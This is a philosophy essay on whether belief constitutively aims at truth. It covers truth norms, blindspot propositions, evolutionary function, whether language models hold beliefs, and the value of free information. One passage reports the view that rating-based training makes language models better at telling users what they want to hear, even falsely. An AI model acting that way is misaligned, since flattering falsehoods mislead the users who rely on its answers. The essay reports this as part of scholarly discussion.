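They also consider Conor McHugh's proposal that the norm evaluates beliefs instead of permitting or forbidding them, so that a true belief is good as a belief and a false one is bad. They answer that excellent safe-cracking skills would be good for a safe-cracker to have, but this gives nobody else a reason to learn safe-cracking. Likewise, a true belief is good as a belief if one has it, but this does not settle whether to have it. Elsewhere, in *Fitting Belief*, McHugh argues that correctness is a third kind of norm, *fittingness*,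 distinct from prescription and evaluation. Fittingness is the relation that fear has to something dangerous.

Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof think that a standard of correctness need not be a norm. There are standards for a well-made spanner, for example, but those standards alone do not oblige anyone to do anything. People deliberating about what to believe may endorse the standard for belief simply as a matter of psychology, and this would be enough to make them attend only to the truth.

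### Norms and motivation

Steglich-Petersen objected in 2006 that people do not usually follow a norm automatically just because they accept it. A person can believe that she ought to give money to charity and still keep it all. Even if the courier accepts that her belief ought to be true, Shah still has to explain why she never defies this norm when she deliberates.

Cowie and Greenberg (2018), in *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity*, develop the objection into a dilemma that does not depend on how the norm is worded. If everyone who accepts the norm is always moved by it, that would explain transparency, but the claim is implausible for norms because weakness of will and depression often prevent people from doing what they judge correct. If people are only usually moved by the norm, it explains only why deliberation is *usually* transparent, and weak regulation for truth explains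 that equally well.

Limiting the claim to rational people does not help. The norm would then explain why rational deliberation is transparent, but a philosopher who rejects the norm could also explain this by saying that rational beliefs, unlike beliefs in general, respond only to evidence. Wishful beliefs would not count against this view, since they are not rational. Shah and Velleman make a weaker claim, that nobody can apply the norm of truth while trying *only* to satisfy some unrelated norm. Cowie and Greenberg reply that this claim still allows the courier to be moved partly by the evidence and partly by what she would like to believe.

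Perhaps belief is an exception, and people cannot fail to believe what they judge it correct to believe. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that someone with a false belief cannot see that it conflicts with the facts, because the belief determines what she takes the facts to be. Cowie and Greenberg offer Hume as a counterexample, since he judged that he had no reason to believe in an external world but could not help believing in it. But Hume did not judge the belief to be *false*, so he is a better example of someone defying a norm of evidence than of truth. The nervous passenger on the plane is a more direct counterexample.

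Cowie and Greenberg apply the same reasoning to "It is raining, but I don't believe it." If the norm of truth holds, anyone who accepts this sentence is committed to "It is correct to believe that it is raining, but I don't believe it." This resembles "I ought to give money to charity, but I don't", which can be a perceptive remark about oneself. The norm therefore does not explain why the original sentence about rain is absurd, since the charity sentence is not absurd in that way.

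The norm may still exist. But the main evidence for it was transparency, and we can explain transparency without the norm by the general principle that nobody can settle a question on grounds she knows to be irrelevant.

### Whether false belief is always wrong

Papineau thinks there is no special norm of belief to explain. Doctors ought to have true beliefs about how to cure diseases, but this is a moral duty, like a driver's duty to drive carefully. Nobody posits a special "automotive" norm to explain the driver's duty. True beliefs can also have personal value, as Papineau's beliefs about when his football team is playing do for him. A historian may value the truth about the past for its own sake, and some truths may have aesthetic value. Where a true belief has no moral, personal or aesthetic value, Papineau sees nothing wrong with a false one. His example is a mistaken belief about the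 names of the kings of ancient Assyria, held by someone who will never act on it or pass it on.

A false belief may sometimes be better than a true one. Suppose John has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. He feels well, is confident that he does not have it, and never takes the test, which spares him much distress. Papineau says that John has done nothing wrong, provided his false belief makes no practical difference to anyone. If there were a special norm against false belief, we could ask how much distress John would have to be spared to justify breaking it. That question seems to have no answer, so Papineau doubts that the norm bears on what John ought to do.

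Engel, who defends the norm of truth, denies that people can weigh truth against other things as they weigh goals for action. A normativist could therefore reply that John's distress bears on whether to take the test, a question about action, while only evidence bears on whether he has cancer. This reply removes the need to weigh truth against distress, but a normativist who gives it concedes that the norm of truth gives John no reason to take the test.

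Papineau accepts that John's belief is incorrect and may be unjustified. He compares "incorrect" and "unjustified" to "best" in chess. A player's best move may be to save her queen, but if she does not care about winning and her opponent would be miserable to lose, it does not follow that she ought to save it.

Papineau would say the same even if sensitivity to a norm of truth were part of what belief is. He imagines a community of "schmelievers", whose beliefs, or something very like them, come from perception and guide action just as ours do, but who have no general rule that these states should be true. He thinks they do nothing wrong when they make a harmless error about blades of grass, and he concludes that our having such a rule does not make it worth following in every case. Even if human beings cannot avoid responding to evidence, that does not make doing so always worthwhile, since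 people also cannot help blinking when they have bet money that they won't.

This seriously challenges the claim that everyone *ought* to avoid false beliefs. It is less of a problem for the constitutive reading of the asymmetry, which requires only that a false belief be incorrect as a belief. Papineau accepts that false beliefs are incorrect in his thin sense of the word, but the arsonist's desire is not incorrect even in that sense.

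If normativists are right, the norm permits people to criticise any false belief, even one that is harmless and well supported by evidence. But it applies equally to an agent who is nearly always right and to one who is nearly always wrong. On Shah's account, people form most beliefs without asking what to believe, so the norm does not influence them. Predicting how many false beliefs an agent will have requires knowing what produces its beliefs and how well that process responds to the facts.

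## Truths that cannot be believed and the wording of the norm

Shah and Velleman's *truth norm* forbids false beliefs and merely permits true ones, but other philosophers have worded the norm differently. The wording determines whether anyone can obey the norm and whether an agent needs any beliefs to obey it.

The table gives five versions. Bp means that a person believes that p, O means "it ought to be that" and P means "it may be that". The arrow → means "if ... then", ↔ means "if and only if", and ¬ means "not".

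| Name | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding norm | O(Bp) ↔ p | One ought to believe p if and only if p is true. |
| Only-if norm | O(Bp) → p | If one ought to believe p, then p is true. |
| Matching norm | O(Bp ↔ p) | One ought to make it so that one believes p if and only if p is true. |
| Permission | P(Bp) ↔ p | One may believe p if and only if p is true. |
| Ban | ¬p → O(¬Bp) | If p is false, one ought not to believe it. |

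### Too many truths

The demanding norm is the most natural way to turn "belief aims at truth" into a rule. It implies that if the bridge is shut, the courier ought to believe that it is. Bykvist and Hattiangadi (2007), in *Does thought imply ought?*, object that this norm requires the impossible. There are infinitely many truths, and some, such as the conjunction of all truths, are too complex for anyone to grasp. If "ought" implies "can", as most philosophers think, nobody has a duty to believe these. Other truths are trivial. Greenberg (2018), in *Should I believe all the truths?*, borrows the example of the length and colour of each hair on David Cameron's left arm. The courier could perhaps find these out, but she does nothing wrong if she doesn't.

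Boghossian avoided the problem by keeping only the "only if" half of the demanding norm. In ordinary English, "You ought to cross only if the light is green" forbids crossing on red. The formula for the norm is weaker, and applied to the traffic light it would mean that you have no duty to cross on red, which leaves you free to cross. Similarly, if the bridge is open, the courier has no duty to believe that it is shut, but she may believe it anyway. If the bridge is shut, nothing follows about what she ought to believe. Bykvist and Hattiangadi conclude that this norm never obligates anyone. Boghossian presumably meant the stronger English sentence, which amounts to the ban on false beliefs.

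The matching norm puts the whole "if and only if" inside the "ought". Bykvist and Hattiangadi object, as Swindlehurst reports in *The Knowledge Norm of Belief*, that this norm doesn't imply that the courier ought to believe that the bridge is shut, even when it is. She ought only to make her belief and the bridge agree, which she could do by opening the bridge. The norm therefore fails to capture the difference in direction of fit between belief and desire. It also doesn't help with truths too complex to grasp, since the courier can't believe them and usually can't make them false.

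More promisingly, Ralph Wedgwood proposed applying the demanding norm only to propositions that a person consciously considers. This excludes truths too complex for anyone to grasp and, for most people, truths about the hairs on a politician's arm. But Bykvist and Hattiangadi raise a further objection that this restriction does not avoid.

### Before and after the belief

Roy Sorensen calls a proposition a *blindspot* if it can be true, but not while anyone believes it. Bykvist and Hattiangadi's example is "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining." Suppose a shower begins at four in the morning and nobody has noticed. The proposition is then true, so if the courier considers it, Wedgwood's norm requires her to believe it. If she does, she also believes that it is raining, which makes the second half of the proposition false. Her belief is therefore false, and the norm no longer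 requires her to have it. If she gives up both this belief and the belief that it is raining, the proposition becomes true again and the norm again requires her to believe it.

The ordinary principle that "ought" implies "can" does not rule this out, because the courier can believe the proposition, just not while it is true. Bykvist and Hattiangadi therefore use a stronger principle, that if someone ought to do something, it must be possible to do it while she still ought to. Paying a debt also ends the duty to pay, but the debtor has then paid what she owed, whereas the courier tried to believe a truth and ended up believing a falsehood.

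*Should You Believe the Truth?* argues that this problem would remain even for a thinker with unlimited memory. The paper interprets "you ought to believe p" as "you believe p in every ideal situation". Suppose it is raining and the courier has not noticed. If an ideal situation is one in which she believes every truth about her *actual* situation, then in it she believes that it is raining and also that she doesn't believe it is raining. The second belief is false in that ideal situation. If an ideal situation is instead one in which she believes every truth about that same situation, she ought to believe that she is omniscient. She also has no duty to believe that there are cats, because some of these situations contain no cats.

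A compromise is that a person ought to believe whatever she would believe if she were omniscient and the world were otherwise as similar as possible. But if she were omniscient, she would know how to cure cancer. Depending on which similarities matter most, she would either tell people or keep the cure to herself, so she ought now to believe, falsely, either that she will spread the cure or that she is letting people die for lack of it. The example also shows why it is difficult to exempt beliefs about one's own beliefs from the norm, because whether someone is generous or secretive depends partly on what she knows.

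One could restrict the norm to propositions that people can truly believe, and forbid belief in blindspots. Bykvist and Hattiangadi reply that a person can truly believe each half of a blindspot by itself. While the shower goes unnoticed, the courier ought to believe that it is raining, and she also ought to believe that nobody believes it is raining. It seems to follow that she ought to believe both together, which the restriction forbids.

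Podlaskowski (2010), in *Unbelievable Thoughts and Doxastic Oughts*, rejects the last step. In his view, duties to believe two propositions add up to a duty to believe their conjunction only if people can truly believe the conjunction. He compares this to the lottery paradox, in which it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that all of them will. This removes the contradiction, but the courier still can't hold both beliefs truly, even if she never joins them. Podlaskowski suggests that the need for consistency might override one of the two duties. In practice, she can look out of the window. Once she believes that it is raining, it is false that nobody believes it, so she no longer has a duty to believe that nobody does. But a norm that requires each of two beliefs and not the pair cannot describe an ideal *set* of beliefs, which is one of the main jobs of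 a truth norm according to *Should You Believe the Truth?*.

### Permissions and bans

Whiting (2010), in *Should I Believe the Truth?*, thinks that Bykvist and Hattiangadi start from the wrong idea of correctness. A pianist who plays the *Moonlight Sonata* correctly plays it in a way she may play it, but there may be many other good ways. Whiting therefore defends the permission. It avoids the problem of complex truths because "may" does not imply "can". If the courier may believe a truth she cannot grasp, that means only that she has no duty not to believe it. Unlike the only-if norm, the permission also rules something out, since if she may believe only truths, she ought not to believe any falsehood.

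Raleigh (2013), in *Belief Norms and Blindspots*, defends the norm that one ought not to believe p if and only if p is false. This norm strengthens the ban by making falsehood the only ground for it, and Raleigh notes that it is equivalent to Whiting's permission. In the case of the unnoticed shower, neither norm gives the courier an impossible duty, since she can obey by not believing the blindspot. However, she *may* believe it until she does, and then it is false and she ought not to. Whiting admits that there is something "fishy" about a permission that ends as soon as someone uses it.

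Raleigh attributes this to the blindspot. Suppose the rain happens to stop just as the courier comes to believe that it is raining. She is not permitted to have this belief, although she would have been a moment earlier, and nobody would think that this shows a fault in the norm. A blindspot differs only in that the belief itself changes the facts.

Raleigh also considers forbidding any belief that *would* be false if one had it, which would rule out blindspots permanently. He objects that this ban is too permissive in the opposite kind of case. Suppose nobody has thought about whether there is a greatest prime number. The proposition "There is no greatest prime, and somebody believes that there is no greatest prime" is then false, but believing it would make it true. The ban would let someone grow more and more confident of this proposition while it is still false. This seems a minor drawback,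 since she ends up with a true belief, but Raleigh prefers the simpler norm.

Wei (2019), in *The Permissible Norm of Truth and "Ought Implies Can"*, argues that the permission faces the same problem as the demanding norm. It implies that people ought not to believe any falsehood, so if "ought" implies "can", they must be able to avoid every false belief. But patients with the Capgras delusion cannot help believing that an impostor has replaced a close relative. Ancient Greek astronomers had every reason to think that the morning star and the evening star were different bodies. And if we were all brains in vats, we could hardly live normal lives without believing that we were not.

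The Greek example is weak because the astronomers could have suspended judgment, which is all the ban requires. The delusion is a better example. Whiting has suggested that a belief someone cannot give up might not be a genuine belief, but Wei replies that this assumes a norm of truth is part of what belief is, which is the point in dispute. Whiting also cannot easily reject the principle that "ought" implies "can", since it was his reason for preferring a permission. Other philosophers do reject it. The paper *‘Ought Implies Can’* lists common counterexamples, including promises people cannot keep and moral obligations that persist despite a compulsion. If those are real obligations, the patient may also have an obligation to give up the delusion, but then the fact that nobody can believe every truth is no objection to the demanding norm.

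### Accuracy and coverage

An agent that believes nothing has no false beliefs, so it obeys both the permission and the ban. Whiting accepts this and points out that believing the truth and believing *only* the truth are different aims. I can avoid error about a city by having no opinions about it. Here *accuracy* means freedom from false belief, and *coverage* means how many of the truths about a subject an agent believes. The demanding norm requires both, while the permission and the ban require only accuracy.

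Greenberg thinks this prevents them from explaining why people should follow evidence. Following evidence is supposed to be the best indirect way of obeying a truth norm, but the best way of avoiding false beliefs is to suspend judgment about everything, because even good evidence is sometimes misleading. Yet it would be unreasonable for the courier to suspend judgment about whether the bridge is shut while looking at the barriers across it.

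Whiting replies that evidence, too, only permits belief. Anyone with good evidence that London is in England also has good evidence that either London is in England or Tolstoy wrote *Great Expectations*, and surely need not believe that as well. Greenberg answers that the ban cannot explain even a permission to believe on good evidence, since doing so would still be riskier than believing nothing. Raleigh instead distinguishes never drawing a conclusion, which may be impractical but is no intellectual mistake, from deliberately suspending judgment despite excellent evidence. Someone who suspends judgment in this way must think that the evidence is inadequate, and this belief is false, so she breaks the ban after all. Greenberg calls this circular, because if the ban were the basic norm of belief, no fallible evidence would be adequate and her belief would be true.

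Greenberg's argument is the stronger one here, although he allows that the ban could be one basic norm among several. He proposes that a person who has any attitude to whether p is true, including suspended judgment, ought to believe p if and only if it is true. He prefers this to Wedgwood's restriction because of cases like that of Diane, who reviews her company's accounts. They show overwhelmingly that her friend John has been embezzling, but she takes care never to consider the question. Wedgwood's norm therefore does not apply to her, but Greenberg's does, because she gives John good reviews and has no plans to sack him, which makes sense only if she thinks he is honest or has suspended judgment.

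Greenberg's norm still requires some odd beliefs. A man playing Trivial Pursuit says that he doesn't know the nationality of the bronze medallist in the men's 100 metres breaststroke at the Seoul Olympics. He has suspended judgment, so he ought to believe the right answer. Greenberg accepts this, but distinguishes what the norm requires from how people should try to obey it. The man has too little evidence to believe any answer, so he should go on suspending judgment. Nor should anyone try to believe a blindspot, because believing it is certain to break the norm, while not believing it complies if the proposition is false. Greenberg therefore rejects Bykvist and Hattiangadi's stronger version of "ought implies can". He thinks its purpose would be to exclude norms that are unfair or give people pointless tasks, and his norm never leads anyone to try to believe a blindspot.

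This answers the objection, but it leaves people with duties that they should never try to fulfil. Swindlehurst tries to avoid that by replacing truth with knowledge, so that anyone who considers whether p ought to believe it if she is in a position to know it, and ought not to believe it otherwise. Nobody is in a position to know a blindspot, since believing it would make it false. But this change makes the logic more complicated. In an example that Swindlehurst takes from Sven Rosenkranz, a woman could count the seven blossoms on a bougainvillea before a storm hits, but she knows that she will never bother and that nobody else is around. She is in a position to know that there are seven blossoms, and that nobody will ever know this, but not to know both together.

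Another option is to say that true belief is good without saying that anyone ought to have it. Truths that are too complex to grasp, or that would become false if believed, are then goods that nobody can obtain. *Should You Believe the Truth?* ends with a view of this kind, which ranks being closer to omniscience above being uncertain, and being uncertain above being mistaken, but gives nobody a duty to reach the best state. Unlike the ban, this view gives coverage some value. But the ranking does not settle how many new true beliefs would make up for one false one, or whether the state of the bridge matters more than the hairs on an arm.

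A *world model* is whatever in an agent lets it predict what its environment will do, including in response to its own actions. It needs coverage as well as accuracy. A blank map contains no errors, but the courier could not use it to predict where a left turn from Mill Street would take her. The blank map satisfies the ban, so the ban gives no reason to expect a capable agent to have a rich world model. Greenberg's norm requires more, but only about questions on which the agent already has some attitude. If the courier never wonders about the far bank of the river, or acts as though she had, she can leave that side of the map empty without breaking either norm.

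## Truth-tracking as a function, and whether machines have beliefs

A norm of truth applies to a belief regardless of how the believer acquired it. Functional accounts instead start with the mechanisms that produce beliefs and why those mechanisms exist.

They rely on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because ancestral hearts helped animals survive and breed by pumping blood, which is why hearts exist today. Millikan calls such an effect a *proper function*. A trait can have a proper function that it does not usually perform. Most sperm never find an ovum, but their function is still to fertilise ova, since sperm exist today only because some earlier ones did so.

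Some mechanisms have the function of matching one thing to another. The mechanism that changes a chameleon's skin has the function of producing a pattern that matches the chameleon's surroundings, so the pattern it should produce depends on where the chameleon is. Sullivan-Bissett thinks that human belief-forming mechanisms likewise have the function of producing beliefs that match how things are. People with true beliefs acted more successfully than people with false ones, and so passed on the mechanisms that produced those beliefs.

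She takes her definition of belief from Lucy O'Brien rather than from this function. On that definition, a state is a belief if, by itself and given a fixed set of desires, it disposes its holder to act in ways that would satisfy those desires if it were true. The courier who believes that the north bridge is shut drives south, which will get her parcels delivered if she is right. Someone's belief that Neptune is very cold may never affect what she does, but it meets the definition because she would use it in a pub quiz.

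The definition does not explain transparency. True beliefs generally help people get what they want, but deliberators, such as the courier wondering about the bridge, don't reason from this fact, and someone who had stopped caring about her desires would still believe whatever she concluded was true. Sullivan-Bissett therefore explains transparency by natural selection. Because true beliefs are useful, selection favoured brain structures that make deliberators respond only to how things are.

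On this view transparency is *contingent*. It holds for believers with our history, but others might deliberate differently. God could also have given people the same structures without selection. Shah thought transparency would hold for any deliberator, but Sullivan-Bissett replies that this treats an accident of human biology as a necessary truth.

Her explanation is only an outline, since she does not identify the brain structures involved. If Steglich-Petersen is right that nobody can settle a question on grounds they know to be irrelevant, we do not need evolution to explain why a deliberator sticks to the evidence. But evolution may still explain why people settle so many questions this way, and why so many of their other beliefs are true.

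### How far selection favoured truth

Nicole Dular and Nikki Fortier gave a similar explanation in 2021 in a debate about reasons for belief. Evidentialists think only evidence can be a reason to believe something, while pragmatists think the benefits of a belief can be a reason too. Transparency seems to favour the evidentialists, since deliberators cannot knowingly believe something for its benefits. Dular and Fortier offer pragmatists an *evolutionary debunking* explanation, which accounts for this restriction without treating it as a guide to what reasons there are. Someone wondering whether there is a tiger over the hill will nearly always do better to consider only the evidence, so evolution favoured a cognitive system that responds to truth. Benefits might still be reasons for belief, even if evolution has left us unable to use them.

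Sullivan-Bissett (2022), in *Debunking Doxastic Transparency*, objects that Dular and Fortier's account ties the function of our belief-forming mechanisms too exclusively to truth. Some false beliefs seem to help people *because* a wish has distorted them. When a man deceives himself about something he could not bear to know, these mechanisms may be doing what they evolved to do. Dular and Fortier considered a "disjunctive" system, which would follow the evidence except when some other belief would be better for survival, and thought it too complex to have evolved. Sullivan-Bissett answers that we already seem to have one. The same mechanisms could have the function of producing true beliefs in some conditions and merely helpful ones in others. Dular and Fortier can allow for this if they restrict their explanation to conscious deliberation, but she says they are then repeating her own account.

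Sullivan-Bissett's examples show that false beliefs can be useful more clearly than they show that evolution selected for them. On her own theory, a false belief that helps someone today performs a function only if the mechanism that produces it exists because similar beliefs helped that person's ancestors. She says it would be surprising if such widespread and helpful beliefs were all malfunctions, but they could also be side effects of mechanisms that evolution favoured for other reasons. Either way, selection for survival is not the same as selection for truth, and a functional account predicts accurate beliefs only where accuracy helped.

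### A state regulated for payoff

Suppose the courier's firm buys a routing program that stores a travel time for every street. Nobody times the vans. Each week the program tries small changes to the stored times and keeps the ones that raise profit. Late deliveries cost the firm much more than early ones, so the stored time for Mill Street rises to twenty minutes, although the drive takes twelve.

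If the program used this figure only to promise delivery times, we could read it as the time to *allow* for Mill Street, and it might be correct. But the program also chooses routes, orders fuel and plans the drivers' shifts as though the street took twenty minutes. The figure guides the program's actions as a belief would, but payoff, rather than truth, regulates it.

Glüer and Wikforss (2013) argue against Velleman, in *Aiming at Truth*, that our beliefs could behave exactly as they do even if the system behind them was designed for practical success. Velleman thought this extremely unlikely, because when he notices that one of his beliefs is false, it begins to change. Glüer and Wikforss accept that his beliefs behave this way but point out that this doesn't show what the mechanism behind them was designed for.

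If belief constitutively aims at truth, the figure for Mill Street is not a belief, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that all beliefs aim at truth. But the vans still avoid Mill Street. This definition of belief settles what to call a system's states, but not whether a capable system would represent its surroundings accurately. Such a system might act on beliefs or on other states that guide action in the same way, and the definition does not determine which.

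Accounts of belief classify the figure differently. On Velleman's teleological account it is not a belief, because the process that regulates it was set up to raise profit. Velleman allowed that training, as well as natural selection, could design a system to track truth, so being artificial does not disqualify the figure. But a teleologist who requires only weak regulation for truth might be tempted to count it as a belief, because it would also fall if the council widened the street.

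A normativist has to say what makes a state subject to the norm. If every state that guides action in this way is subject to it, the figure is an incorrect belief, even if it makes money. If the holder must be guided by the norm, the program has no beliefs, because it never considers whether Mill Street takes twenty minutes. Shah and Velleman also require at least weak regulation for truth, so their answer depends partly on the same question as the teleologist's. Glüer and Wikforss object that if being subject to the norm were enough to make a state a belief, it could be a belief no matter how it behaved. They imagine a "wild man" whose supposed beliefs have no logical connection with each other or with the evidence, and do not make sense of anything he does.

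On Sullivan-Bissett's account, the figure is a belief, provided the program has something like a desire for profit. The belief is false, but not because of a malfunction, since the process behind it never had the function of producing true figures. On a stronger functional account, a state is a belief *only* if its mechanism has the function of producing truths, which would exclude the figure. Sullivan-Bissett rejects this account because of Donald Davidson's "Swampman". Lightning destroys a man in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy talks and acts as he did but has no evolutionary history, so on the stronger account it has no beliefs. Glüer and Wikforss use the same case against Velleman. They would prefer to define belief by its whole present role, which includes responding to evidence and providing reasons for actions and further beliefs.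 On that view, the figure for Mill Street is a doubtful case, since a driver's stopwatch readings could not change it.

Kate Nolfi thinks belief has a different function, which is to serve as a map that helps people achieve whatever ends they have. Suppose Bella would benefit greatly from falsely believing that 2343 is prime. Nolfi thinks we could still criticise the belief, because forming beliefs in that way would normally get Bella into trouble. We could criticise the figure for Mill Street on similar grounds, since it makes money only while late deliveries are so expensive, and the firm might change its prices. This is a more promising reason to expect accuracy than any definition of belief, but it depends on how much an agent's circumstances and goals vary.

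### Whether training confers a function

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce the *loss*, a measure of its errors. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard training as a form of artificial selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped animals survive. Similarly, a setting of the parameters has the function of doing whatever it did to reduce the loss.

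One objection is that natural selection works on random variation, while gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates which changes will reduce the loss. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) answers by comparing training to selective breeding. Breeders also control how offspring vary, and we still call what they do selection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers an alternative for those who think selection requires a population of rivals. It argues that functions can also come from learning or design, provided that a system's internal states reliably guide it to success.

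So training can probably confer functions, but it is harder to say which ones. To represent the world, a model's states need functions that involve the world, but during *pre-training*, the first stage of training, the model only predicts text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) doubts that anyone can find a suitable function at this stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more hopeful about models after a later stage, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters know things about the world and can prefer an answer because it is true.

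*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that since language models learn only to predict text, any beliefs they have are about statistical patterns in text. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), think that this kind of argument confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and humans came to track the truth about some things as a result. Similarly, a model asked to continue the sentence "New Orleans is in" may do better if it represents where New Orleans is.

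This is a good reply to the claim that such beliefs are impossible, and it agrees with the functional account, which requires only that tracking truth was one of the things that reduced the loss. But it also shows where we should expect truth-tracking to fail. If most people who write about a subject are mistaken, a model will predict their words better by representing what they think than by representing the truth, though it could represent both. Later training on ratings has a similar limit. Herrmann and Levinstein describe it as making models better at telling users what they want to hear, which is sometimes false.

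### Criteria for belief in language models

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model, in patterns of activity that mark a sentence as true or false. They propose four conditions that a pattern can meet to varying degrees, including use, coherence and uniformity. *Use* requires that the model rely on the pattern as it would on a belief when working out what to write. If a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy walk, but recommends a newspaper after researchers reverse the pattern for "umbrellas keep people dry", that is evidence of use. *Coherence* requires that the pattern mark sentences in a roughly consistent way, including when they are reworded. *Uniformity* requires that the same pattern work across subjects, such as cities and numbers.

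The remaining condition, *accuracy*, is that what researchers read from the pattern must be mostly true, at least on subjects where they expect the model to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because attributing beliefs to a model is meant to explain its success, and they think true beliefs explain it. If a model succeeded without representing truth well, something other than beliefs would better explain its success.

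They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. But a model trained on carefully chosen falsehoods could then have reasonable but terrible beliefs. They prefer to require accuracy because it is easier to test and explains success better, though they allow that reasonableness might suit models trained on specially prepared data.

The accuracy condition covers only settled questions. Donald Davidson argued that anyone interpreting an unknown language has to assume that its speakers are mostly right, and Herrmann and Levinstein apply this first to obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. A speaker who is right about the rain can still be wrong about monetary policy. Likewise, researchers can test a model on the capital of France but not on free will or string theory, where they have no agreed answers to compare with the model's. Accuracy about capitals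 is therefore partly a condition for saying that the model has beliefs at all, so citing it as a discovery about how accurate those beliefs are would be circular. The condition leaves open how accurate the model's beliefs are about anything else.

Accuracy is also not enough to identify a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein tested an earlier method that had picked out true sentences with high accuracy, but only on sentences without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A method can also succeed by detecting a property that true sentences usually have, such as being easy to verify online.

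*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four conditions to the patterns in language models that represent emotions. It finds the best evidence for use and some for coherence, but says that accuracy has no direct counterpart, because such a pattern has no fact to be correct about. Accuracy is therefore the condition that most clearly distinguishes belief from other states that guide what a model does.

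Other researchers have proposed tests of belief that don't measure accuracy. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single number for how strongly a model believes something could predict its answers to many different questions. Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and survey experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, they asked the model to say how likely something was as a number, as one of five ranges and on a five-point rating scale, and to make thirteen decisions. Some decisions presented the same choice in different forms, such as a bet or a comparison of how bad two kinds of error would be. The researchers then inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

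For the most capable models, these predictions ranked the cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Less capable models did much worse, and often changed their decisions when the same choice was presented as a bet. These results weaken Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt that anyone could find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. They do not settle whether a belief must also be a particular kind of internal state, which Smolin and Wilder leave open. Since the test compares a model's answers with each other, a model that consistently suspected the wrong player of being the werewolf could also pass.

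Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, also use criteria that do not mention truth: whether a model endorses a proposition, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. They were testing for *core* beliefs, which support many others and which people protect even when they cannot answer a challenge. They note that such beliefs can be false. The models they tested sometimes gave up even elementary truths under conversational pressure, without any evidence against them. This counts against calling those commitments core beliefs, though they could still be beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein had left open whether a model's beliefs need to be stable over time.

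The routing program's figure for Mill Street would probably pass a test like Smolin and Wilder's, because that one number predicts the program's routes, fuel orders and shifts. Whether the program met an accuracy requirement would depend on which streets the testers had timed.

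## Whether accurate belief is useful or valuable in itself

Identifying which of an agent's states are beliefs does not explain why the agent should want them to be accurate. According to *epistemic instrumentalism*, reasons to believe in line with the evidence come from the believer's goals. For example, a courier who sees barriers across a bridge has reason to believe that it is shut because she wants to deliver her parcels. The rival view, which Müller and Díaz call *intrinsicalism* in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, is that evidence gives people reasons for belief whatever their goals, and that nothing more basic explains this.

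Instrumentalism appeals to philosophers who distrust unexplained facts about what people ought to do, because the idea of a means to an end isn't mysterious. *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (Brössel, Eder and Huber 2014) quotes W. V. Quine's description of the study of good reasoning as "the technology of truth-seeking". Intrinsicalism is appealing because people seem to have reason to believe what their evidence supports even when they don't care about the subject.

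### The value of free information

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should use all her evidence about the race rather than just some of it, since the probability she reached either way could be correct relative to the evidence she used. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a proof that an ideal agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back further, to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

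Suppose someone offers the courier a bet that pays her 10 if the north bridge is open and costs her 10 if it is shut. She thinks the two are equally likely. Her *expected utility* from betting, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is 0. Declining also gives her 0. But if she can first find out for free whether the bridge is open, she will bet and win 10 if it is, and decline if it isn't. Her expected utility is then 5, so the information is worth 5 to her.

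| Agent | Bet pays if open | Bet pays if shut | Expected without looking | Expected after looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 10 | −10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent with opposite payoffs | −10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent who does not care | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two agents hope for opposite things, yet they have equally good reason to find out whether the bridge is open. The value of looking depends on how unsure they are. If the courier were 90% confident that the bridge was open, she would bet anyway and expect 8, and looking would raise this only to 9. If she were certain, she would expect to gain nothing by looking, even if she were wrong. Imperfect information can also be valuable. If she thought the bridge was equally likely to be open or closed, a report from a dispatcher who is right 80% of the time in either case would be worth 3 to her.

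Good's proof works for any number of options and any payoffs. Let f(j,k) be what option j contributes to the agent's expected utility through the cases in which her observation has result k. If she doesn't look, she has to pick one option for every result, and the best she can expect is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k). If she looks, she can pick the best option for each result separately, and she expects Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k). The second sum can't be smaller:

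Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k)

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes. A government that can choose a different tax system for each state will do at least as well as one that must choose a single system for the whole country, because it can always choose the same system everywhere. The agent expects to do strictly better if she thinks some result might make another choice better than her original one.

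True information can still lead someone to a worse choice. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) describes a person who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to him, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so he would stay in. If he learns that it isn't raining, the average rises to 10 and he goes out. If it is windy, he then gets 6 instead of the 8 he would have had by staying in. But before he finds out whether it is raining, he expects to benefit from knowing, because he would gain 6 if it is sunny and lose only 2 if it is windy.

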